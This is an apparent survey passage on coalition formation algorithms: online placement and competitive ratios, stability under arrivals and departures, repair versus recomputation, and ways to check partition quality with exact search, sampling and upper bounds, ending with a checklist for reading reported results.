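Most of the methods so far start with a complete list of agents, but companies hire people, players log on to games and robots break down. When agents join or leave, GRAPE lets the others continue from their current coalitions. *Online coalition formation* is a stricter model in which agents arrive one at a time. Each newcomer reveals how much it and the agents already present value each other, and a program must put it in an existing coalition or a new one before the next agent arrives. In the basic model, that placement is final.

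The usual measure of such a program is its *competitive ratio*. A program with ratio c reaches at least 1/c of the welfare of the best partition in hindsight, whatever the agents' values and order of arrival. Limits on this ratio hold even with unlimited computing power, because the program must act without knowing the future.

### How one early pairing can ruin the result

Suppose agents 1 and 2 arrive and value each other at 1, so the program pairs them. Agent 3 then arrives. It and agent 1 value each other at 100, while it and agent 2 value each other at −100. Welfare stays at 2 whether agent 3 stays alone or joins the pair, because the two large values cancel if it joins. Pairing agents 1 and 3 would have given 200. Keeping agents 1 and 2 apart is also risky, because if nobody else arrives, welfare is 0 instead of 2.

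Flammini, Monaco and colleagues (2021), in *On the Online Coalition Structure Generation Problem*, extend this example to many latecomers. If 998 agents of agent 3's type arrive, all indifferent to each other, the best partition puts them all with agent 1, for a welfare of 199,600. The program's partition still has a welfare of 2.

Suppose every nonzero value has an absolute value between 1 and W. Flammini and colleagues prove that no deterministic program has a ratio below W(n − 2). The greedy rule, which puts each newcomer where doing so raises welfare the most, achieves this ratio except when W is very close to 1. The table gives the best possible ratios for deterministic programs, with an example of 1,000 agents and W = 10.

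| Game | Best ratio | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additively separable | W(n − 2), or n − 1 if larger | 9,980 |
| Additively separable, at most α agents per coalition | 2W(α − 1) | 80 for α = 5 |
| Additively separable, at most k coalitions | none | no guarantee |
| Fractional | 4W | 40 |
| Fractional, all values 0 or 1 | 4 | 4 |

If all values are 1, 0 or −1, the greedy ratio in the first row is 999. This is close to the worst-case limit for any fast algorithm that knows all the agents in advance, so making placements final worsens the ratio only slightly in this case. Most of the loss from final placement comes from large differences in value.

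A limit on the number of coalitions removes the guarantee altogether. Suppose there can be only two coalitions, and three agents arrive who are indifferent to each other. Two of them must share a coalition. The next agent values one of these two at 1 and the other at −1, so welfare stays at 0 wherever it goes, although the best partition has a welfare of 2. A planner with a fixed number of teams therefore can't rely only on how agents are placed when they arrive.

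### Random order, second thoughts and waiting

In these examples, an adversary chooses each newcomer to exploit the previous decision. Real arrivals are less adversarial. If the four agents of the first section arrive in random order, the greedy rule reaches the best partition in 16 of the 24 orders. In the other eight, the first two arrivals are a and c or b and d, and the rule ends at {a,c}, {b,d}.

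Bullinger and Romen (2023), in *Online Coalition Formation under Random Arrival or Coalition Dissolution*, let an adversary choose the values but not the arrival order. The ratio no longer depends on W under this assumption, but the greedy rule's ratio still grows as n². Suppose a and b value each other at 1, each also has 499 minor friends worth 0.001, and all other values are −1. Greedy placement pairs a with b only if a arrives before b and b arrives before all of a's minor friends, or the same with a and b swapped. The probability of this is 2/(500 × 501), about 1 in 125,000.

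They instead leave each agent in the first half on its own and place the second half greedily, so the early agents stay free for better partners. If n is known in advance, this gives a ratio of at most 2n. Otherwise, the process can be repeated on blocks of 2, 4, 8 and more agents, which worsens the ratio by a constant factor. It is not known whether a much better method exists, since Bullinger and Romen can only rule out ratios below 3.

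They also study programs that may break up a coalition when someone arrives, pairing the newcomer with one member and leaving each of the others on its own. Doing this for every small gain is a mistake. Suppose 1,000 agents arrive in a chain, where each values the one before it slightly more than the last two valued each other. A program that always takes the gain breaks up a pair at almost every arrival and finishes with one pair. Bullinger and Romen's rule breaks up a pair only if the new one is worth at least 1 + √2/2 ≈ 1.71 times as much. No new pair in the chain meets that threshold, so the program finishes with 500 pairs.

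The rule's ratio is about 5.83n, and no program can guarantee a ratio below n/12. In the first example, the rule breaks up agents 1 and 2 and reaches 200, but it forms only pairs, so it gains nothing from the other 997 latecomers.

Pairs are a much better approximation in fractional games. *The Power of Matching for Online Fractional Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, Romen and Schlenga, 2025) gives a program that achieves a ratio of 6 + 4√2, about 11.7, when it can break up coalitions, and proves that no deterministic program can do better. If agents arrive in random order and placements are final, a randomised program achieves 6. Neither ratio depends on the number of agents or the size of the values.

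Another option is to make newcomers wait. *Delayed Assignments in Online Non-Centroid Clustering with Stochastic Arrivals* (Cohen, 2026) studies groups of fixed sizes whose members want to be close to each other, such as players of similar skill. The aim is to minimize the distance between members plus the time they spend waiting. Two waiting agents may start a group once their combined waiting time is at least the distance between them, so agents accept more distant partners the longer they wait. If their distance is 10 and the second arrives 4 seconds after the first, they can start a group once the first has waited 7 seconds and the second 3. If arrivals' positions are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, the expected total of distance and waiting time stays within a constant factor of the best as the number of agents grows.

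### Staying stable without moving anyone

In *Stability in Online Coalition Formation*, Bullinger and Romen (2025) study which stability requirements a program can meet after every arrival when placements are final. They consider only games that have a stable partition. In the table, "no" means that in some games the chance of success is arbitrarily close to 0, even for a program that makes random choices.

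| Requirement | Any values except 0 | Friends 1, enemies −1 | Friend-seeking | Enemy-averse | Friends 1, neutrals 0, enemies −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, individually or core stable | no | no | no | no | no |
| Contractually Nash stable | no | if symmetric | no | if symmetric | no |
| Contractually individually stable | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pareto optimal | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

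To keep the partition contractually Nash stable, a newcomer joins a friend who is alone. If no friend is alone, it joins any coalition that contains a friend, and if there is no such coalition, it stays alone. Every agent who is not alone has a friend in its coalition who will veto its departure. An agent who is alone has at most one friend in any coalition, because friends who arrived later would have joined an agent who was alone instead of an existing coalition. If an enemy counts for at least as much as a friend, the lone agent gains nothing by joining one.

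The same vetoes can hold a bad group together. Suppose two friends arrive, then two more friends of each, and all other pairs are enemies. All six end up in one group with a welfare of −10. Four of them would rather be alone, and splitting the six into two groups of three would give a welfare of 4.

The program for Pareto optimality is an online version of serial dictatorship. The first member of each coalition is its founder, and a newcomer joins the oldest coalition whose founder likes the newcomer. If the agents of the four-agent game arrive in the order a, b, c, d, this produces {a,b,c}, {d}, the lopsided partition from the first section. Every Pareto optimal partition is also contractually individually stable, so the program meets both requirements.

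A neutral pair followed by a third agent can force any deterministic program into an unstable partition. Suppose a and b arrive and are indifferent to each other. If the program puts them together, the next agent, c, is b's friend and a's enemy. Then b wants to join c if c stays out, a wants to leave if c joins, and nobody objects to either move. If the program keeps a and b apart, c is a friend of both, and whichever of them is not grouped with c wants to join c and is welcome.

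An algorithm that can't move agents once they are placed can't guarantee individual stability, even in symmetric games with only friends and enemies. The proof uses a game where 961 mutual enemies arrive first. The next agent has 31 friends among them, and only the last arrival reveals which of the 31 belongs in its group. The algorithm must place the agent before then, so its chance of success is at most 1 in 31. Maintaining Nash, individual or core stability therefore requires moving agents that have already been placed.

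### When an agent leaves

Losing one agent can also destroy stability. *Robustness against Agent Failure in Hedonic Games* (Igarashi, Ota and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three friend-seeking agents, where b is friends with a and c, who are enemies. If all three are together and b leaves, a and c will separate. If a and b are together and a leaves, b will join c. For every partition of these agents, there is an agent whose loss leaves the remaining partition without even contractual individual stability.

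For symmetric friend-seeking games, Igarashi and colleagues show exactly when a partition can remain Nash stable after losing any k agents. In each connected part of the friendship network, either all members must be mutual friends or each must have at least k + 1 friends. A program can check this condition quickly, but the surviving partition puts each connected part in one coalition, which is often the grand coalition. For individual stability, deciding whether a partition can survive even one loss is NP-complete.

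Planning for every possible loss is therefore demanding, and repairing the partition afterwards is usually more practical.

### Place, repair or recompute

A planner can place newcomers and never move anyone, repair the partition with a few moves after each change, or compute a new partition from scratch. The table compares these policies for 1,000 agents in 50 coalitions, with additive values and one central computer.

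| Policy | Work after a change | Agents who change coalition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and never move | about 1,000 steps | none | early mistakes last, and gaps stay open after departures |
| Repair | about 52,000 steps per move | as many as the planner allows | can stop at a poor partition that no allowed move improves |
| Recompute | a fraction of a second to many hours | possibly almost all | disruption |

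Placement suits cases where agents are hard to move, such as employees with contracts, or where they arrive too fast for anything else. It works best when group sizes have a limit, values don't differ too much, and similarity behaves like distance. The method in *Online Correlation Clustering with Metric Weights* (Davies, Moseley and Newman, 2026) keeps the total disagreement within a constant factor of the best without ever moving an agent. Disagreement here means similar agents who are apart and dissimilar ones who are together. Each group has a central member who determines which newcomers may join. Whenever the group doubles in size, the program picks a more typical centre or closes the group.

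Davies and colleagues report that, without the distance property, the ratio for disagreements grows in proportion to n if nobody can move. They credit Cohen-Addad and colleagues with showing that about log n moves per agent are enough to keep the ratio constant, and that no method can do so with fundamentally fewer. For 1,000 agents, the natural logarithm is about 7. This is evidence for repair, although the result concerns disagreements rather than welfare.

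On a central computer, repair fits easily into five minutes. At a billion steps a second, the 52,000 steps for one move take about 0.05 milliseconds, which leaves time for more than five million moves. Disruption limits repair more than computing time does, and the planner can control it by ignoring small gains. In a symmetric additively separable game, each move raises the internal value by the mover's gain. If that value is 200 below its maximum and the planner allows only moves that gain the mover 10 or more, the repair takes at most 20 moves.

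Without a central computer, communication limits how quickly agents can repair a partition. When agents never prefer more co-workers, one arrival in a stable partition causes at most n moves (see the GRAPE section). With 1,000 agents who can all hear each other and a tenth of a second per move, the worst case is 100 seconds. Three successive arrivals could use up the five minutes, though typical repairs are much shorter.

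Recomputing is worthwhile when repair gets stuck, as single-agent moves do at {a,c}, {b,d} in the four-agent game. It also makes sense before a mission starts or after a change so large that most agents need new tasks anyway. LN-GRAPE-S recomputes fast enough with 1,000 robots but not with 10,000 robots and thousands of small tasks, where only repair can meet the time limit. When there is time for both, the planner can repair immediately, recompute in the background and adopt the new partition only if the gain justifies the moves.

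Recomputing an exact solution is rarely practical. *Large-scale, Dynamic and Distributed Coalition Formation with Spatial and Temporal Constraints* (Capezzuto, Tarapore and Ramchurn, 2021) studies emergency crews whose tasks have locations and deadlines. A standard exact solver took hours on problems as small as five agents and ten tasks. The paper's method, D-CTS, reassigns only the agents who are free at each time step, so crews that are working or travelling keep their tasks. Each free agent picks a task that is close and urgent, and D-CTS then assigns each task the smallest team that can finish it in time. In simulations based on London Fire Brigade records, with up to 150 agents and 3,000 tasks, D-CTS completed 3.79% more tasks than a leading distributed method, with about a tenth of the communication.

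## Checking how good a partition is

A planner can judge a partition without knowing which method produced it. With up to about 25 agents, a program can check within minutes whether anyone would leave and how far welfare is below the maximum. With 1,000 agents, it can still test every single-agent move, but it usually has to use partial tests for the core and upper bounds on welfare.

### Would one agent move?

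The Nash stability test from an earlier section compares each agent's total value for every coalition in an additively separable game. An agent's *gain* from moving is the value of its best alternative, which may be 0 for being alone, minus its present utility. The partition is Nash stable if no agent's gain is above 0.

Applied to {a,b,c}, {d} in the four-agent game, the test finds three agents who want to move:

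| Agent | Present utility | In the other coalition | Alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | −4 | 0 | −5 |
| b | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| c | −2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The test takes about a millisecond for 1,000 agents. For individual stability, the program also checks whether any member of the new coalition would veto the move. Here a would veto d's arrival, but d would welcome b or c. In a fractional game, the program divides each total by the coalition's size, including the agent itself. A member then objects if it values the newcomer below its own current utility.

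The gains are more informative than a yes-or-no stability test. If the largest gain is 1 and changing coalition carries a penalty of 2, no agent will move, even though the partition is not Nash stable.

The test should use the agents' real utilities and actual coalitions. Under the switch rule of Saad and colleagues, a partition can count as stable just because agents refuse to return to earlier coalitions. If a GRAPE run stops early, robots may still disagree about which robots are in which coalition.

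### Would a group leave?

Checking core stability is coNP-complete, but cheap tests settle some cases. A program can try every pair and trio of 1,000 agents in seconds. It can then rule out agents that have no reason to join any breakaway group:

1. Start with all agents as candidates.
2. For each candidate, add up its positive values for the other candidates. No group of candidates can give it more than this.
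3. Drop every candidate whose total is no higher than its present utility, and repeat step 2 with the rest.

If no candidates remain, the partition is core stable. Suppose a single link connects two triangles of friends, and each triangle is a coalition. Friends are worth 1 and strangers −1, so everyone has a utility of 2. The four agents without the extra link can never get more than 2, so they drop out. The other two can then get at most 1, from each other, so they drop out as well.

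In other games the test is inconclusive. For the partition {a,b}, {c,d} in the four-agent game, each agent has a total of 5 and a utility of 3, so all four remain candidates and the program has to check all 15 possible groups.

If no value is negative, the totals are exact, and any candidates who remain would all gain by leaving together. Putting everyone in one group is then trivially best, unless the planner needs a certain number of teams. *Forming k coalitions and facilitating relationships in social networks* (Sless, Hazon and colleagues, 2018) studies an organiser who needs exactly k coalitions. A breakaway counts only if k coalitions remain afterwards, so the group that leaves must include every member of exactly one existing coalition and leave at least one member behind in each of the others.

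Sless and colleagues show that checking a partition against such groups takes polynomial time when few values are negative, although finding a stable partition remains intractable. In every real social network they tested, the partition with the highest welfare passed the check. A planner with similar data can therefore maximise welfare first and then check whether the result is in the core. The check can still fail, as it does for the best partition of the four-agent game in an earlier section.

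### What sampling can establish

When a program cannot try every group, it can try a random sample. *ε-fractional core stability in Hedonic Games* (Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues, 2023) bases a stability requirement on this idea. A partition is *ε-fractional core stable* if less than a fraction ε of all possible coalitions would break away. In the four-agent game, 2 of the 15 coalitions would leave {a,c}, {b,d}, so that partition is stable in this sense for any ε above 2/15, or about 13.3%.

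For anonymous games, where agents care only about group size, Fioravanti and colleagues can always find a partition with a small ε. Their argument works as follows for 1,000 agents:

- More than 99.8% of all groups have between 450 and 550 members, because a random group includes each agent with a probability of one half.
- There are 101 sizes in this range, so at least ten agents have the same favourite among them. The program puts those ten in a coalition of that size.
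- A random group includes none of the ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024. If it includes one of them and its size is in the range, that agent gains nothing and refuses to leave.

At most about 0.25% of all groups would therefore break away. But the argument covers only ten agents, and the other 990 may all prefer being alone to being in their assigned groups. Fioravanti and colleagues acknowledge that their partitions may not be individually rational.

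They prove a similar result for fractional games with values of 0 or 1, where ε shrinks rapidly as the number of agents, n, grows. The proof relies on about n^(1/3)/124 agents who are unlikely to join a breakaway. That number reaches one only at about 1.9 million agents, so the proof gives no useful guarantee for a thousand agents.

Uniform sampling also misses the small groups that are most likely to leave. Suppose 1,000 agents form 250 separate copies of the four-agent game, each partitioned into {a,c} and {b,d}. Every agent has a partner it would rather leave with. But a random group has about 500 agents and almost always includes at least one that would be worse off, so only a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸² of all groups would break away.

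A planner can instead sample from the groups that might plausibly form, such as groups of five or sets of mutual friends. Fioravanti and colleagues extend their definition to any sampling rule, but a partition with a small ε may no longer exist. They show that for some anonymous games and sampling rules, every partition has an ε above 1/128.

If a program draws a million groups independently and finds none that would leave, the planner can be 95% confident that fewer than three in a million groups would. If the share were exactly three in a million, the program would have only about a 5% chance of finding none. But 1,000 agents can form 8.25 trillion groups of five, so as many as 25 million of them might still want to leave. Sampling can therefore prove that a partition is unstable by finding one group that would leave, but it can't prove that a partition is stable.

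### Finding the best partition exactly

For small games, a program can compare a partition with the optimum, which dynamic programming finds in about 3ⁿ steps for n agents. It first scores each group by the sum of its members' utilities, then checks whether splitting the group would be better. In the four-agent game, {a,b,c} is worth 2 as one coalition and 6 when split into {a,b} and {c}. All four agents are worth 4 together, but the best results for {a,b} and {c,d} add up to 12.

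Memory also limits the standard method, which keeps three tables with an entry for every possible group of agents (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2009, *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*). At eight bytes an entry, the tables take 0.8 GB for 25 agents and 26 TB for 40. The method produces no partition until it finishes.

Rahwan and colleagues developed a search that can stop early. It sorts partitions by the sizes of their coalitions. For 24 agents there are only 1,575 combinations of sizes, compared with about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ partitions. The program finds the most valuable coalition of each size and adds these values up to get an upper bound for each combination. In the four-agent game, the highest values for sizes 1 to 4 are 0, 6, 2 and 4:

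| Coalition sizes | Upper bound | Partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 + 1 + 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 + 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 |

The program starts with the partitions into two pairs and finds one worth 12. No other combination of coalition sizes can beat that, so the program checks at most three partitions before stopping. With 25 agents, it took about 250 seconds on the hardest test problems and 0.3 seconds on the easiest to find a partition and prove that its value was at least 90% of the best possible. A general-purpose integer programming solver ran out of memory with more than 18 agents.

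*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) speeds up dynamic programming by skipping some coalition sizes. With four agents, the program can reach every combination of sizes by splitting only groups of four and groups of two, so it never needs to split a group of three. A separate program finds the sets of sizes that take the least computation, once for each number of agents, and several processes then search in parallel. The last two times in the table are extrapolated, assuming the time triples with each extra agent.

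| Agents | Possible coalitions | Steps (3ⁿ) | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,767 | 14 million | 0.011 s |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 3.5 billion | 1.0 s |
| 22 | 4,194,303 | 31 billion | 7.9 s |
| 25 | 34 million | 850 billion | about 3.5 min |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | about 14 h |

Five minutes is therefore enough for about 25 agents. Taguelmimt and colleagues call heuristics the only practical option for problems too large for exact methods.

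Task allocation requires both dividing agents into coalitions and deciding which coalition does which task. *An anytime algorithm for optimal simultaneous coalition structure generation and assignment* (Präntare and Heintz, 2020) solves both problems together, and *Hybrid Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation and Assignment* (2021) combines their search with dynamic programming. A simple dynamic program can add one task at a time, so ten tasks take about ten times as long as one.

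An exact solver can also test parts of a large partition. If 1,000 agents are in 200 coalitions of five, there are 19,900 pairs of coalitions. Finding the best way to rearrange the ten agents in each pair takes about a second for all the pairs together. Doing the same for every set of three coalitions would take about five hours.

### Searching along a network

The search is smaller if agents can form a coalition only when a network connects them. In an additively separable game, this restriction doesn't limit the utilities agents can get if the network links every pair with a nonzero value, because splitting a disconnected coalition into its connected parts changes nobody's utility.

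*Algorithms for Graph-Constrained Coalition Formation in the Real World* (Bistaffa, Farinelli and colleagues, 2016) presents CFSS, a program that uses this kind of restriction. CFSS starts with each agent alone and considers one link at a time. It either merges the two coalitions that the link connects or marks the link so that they stay apart for the rest of that branch of the search. Each possible partition comes up exactly once, and the program drops a branch when an upper bound shows that it can't beat the best partition found so far.

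With 30 agents and about four links each, CFSS examined 0.0045% of the possible partitions when coalition values came from links, with a penalty for large coalitions. On samples of the Twitter network, it found optimal partitions for up to 45 agents within a time limit of about 28 hours. Its running time depends as much on the number of links as on the number of agents. With another value formula, CFSS was 44 times slower than an older exact method on 30 agents with about six links each.

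### Upper bounds for large games

In large games, a planner can compare a partition's welfare with an upper bound on the optimum. This is feasible only if coalition values follow some rule. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues prove in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* that without such a rule, any guarantee for n agents requires searching at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions, because an unseen coalition could have any value.

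If no coalition has a negative value, checking the grand coalition and every division into two groups is just enough to guarantee a fraction of the optimal value. The best of these partitions has at least 1/n of the optimal value, where n is the number of agents. Also checking the partition with everyone alone doubles this guarantee. For 20 agents, this means checking 524,289 partitions to guarantee a tenth of the optimum. For 1,000 agents, there are too many partitions to check.

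In an additively separable game, an agent's utility can't exceed the sum of its positive values, so adding these sums over all agents gives an upper bound on welfare. In the four-agent game, each agent has positive values of 3 and 2, so the bound is 4 × 5 = 20. The partition {a,b}, {c,d} is optimal with welfare 12, but the bound only shows that it achieves at least 12/20 = 60% of the best welfare.

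The bound is loose because it allows a to be with both b and c, who dislike each other. Separating a and b loses 3, separating a and c loses 2, and keeping all three together loses 4 because b and c are together. Every partition therefore loses at least 2 on this trio, and at least 2 on b, c and d. Both trios include the pair b and c, but the two losses can be added because the pair's value of −4 covers a loss of 2 in each. The total loss is at least 4, or 8 in welfare, which counts each pair twice. This lowers the bound from 20 to 12, the true optimum.

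A program can go through all 166 million trios of 1,000 agents in seconds to compute a bound on the best possible partition's value. The bound is valid as long as the program never uses the same part of a value twice. A linear program gives a bound at least as tight, but needs about 500 million constraints.

Other features of a problem also tighten the bound:

- If coalitions can have at most s members, each agent counts only its s − 1 highest positive values. With a limit of two, the bound for the four-agent game is 4 × 3 = 12.
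- In a fractional game, each agent counts the best average it could get from its favourites. In the four-agent game this is 3/2 = 1.5 with one and 5/3 ≈ 1.67 with two, so the bound is 6.67. The partition {a,b}, {c,d} has a fractional welfare of 6, at least 90% of the optimum.
- During a search, separating two agents removes their value from the bound. In CFSS, keeping a and b apart would lower the bound from 20 to 14.
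- If there are too few robots for all the tasks, the program can fill tasks in order of value per robot and count the last one in part. Suppose 12 robots face tasks worth 50, 30 and 20 that need five robots each. The bound is 50 + 30 + 20 × 2/5 = 88. Completing the first two tasks gives a percent utility of 80, but at least 91% of what was possible.

GRAPE's bound, which an earlier section worked out for five agents, is another option when the partition is Nash stable.

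Bistaffa and colleagues used CFSS to divide 2,732 British households into groups that buy electricity together. After 100 seconds, CFSS had a partition guaranteed to be at least 88% as good as the optimum. A heuristic with no guarantee found partitions 3–9% better in the same time. A planner can use the heuristic's partition and check its quality with the bound from CFSS.

They also report at least 89% of the optimum for 30,000 agents, but they calculated this percentage differently. Because values could be negative in that test, they subtracted a lower bound on welfare from both the partition's welfare and the upper bound before dividing. In the four-agent game, leaving everyone alone gives a welfare of 0, which is 0% of the upper bound of 20. The negative values add up to −16, and subtracting this from both numbers gives 16/36, or 44%, for the same partition.

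A ratio close to 100% proves that a partition is good, provided nobody has added a constant to the values. A low ratio may mean that the partition is poor or that the bound is loose.

### A checklist for reported results

1. What does the score count? Welfare and percent utility can disagree completely, as with the six robots that split evenly between two tasks needing five each. If the score is a ratio, the denominator may be the optimum, an upper bound or only the best result among the methods tested.

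2. Could the agents have completed every task? If so, as in the tests of GRAPE-S and its successors, a score near 100% gives little indication of how the method handles shortages.

3. How did the authors generate the problems? A common recipe sets a coalition's value to its size times a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. For 20 agents, every partition then has an expected value of 20, but the standard deviation is 2 for the grand coalition and 0.45 for everyone alone. Rahwan and colleagues prove that such recipes favour partitions with few coalitions. They propose one that gives every partition's value the same distribution, and their own solver was slowest on it.

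4. Did a distributed method run on one machine? If so, the reported time is the work of all the agents added together, and it leaves out the time they would spend waiting for messages.

5. Which network did the test assume? GRAPE-S, for example, sent far more data when messages could arrive late or get lost.

6. Does the paper report the worst run as well as the average? The worst run of LN-GRAPE-S, for example, was far below its average. The number of runs matters too. If a method succeeds in all of 25 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. After 200 successful runs, the limit is about 1.5%.
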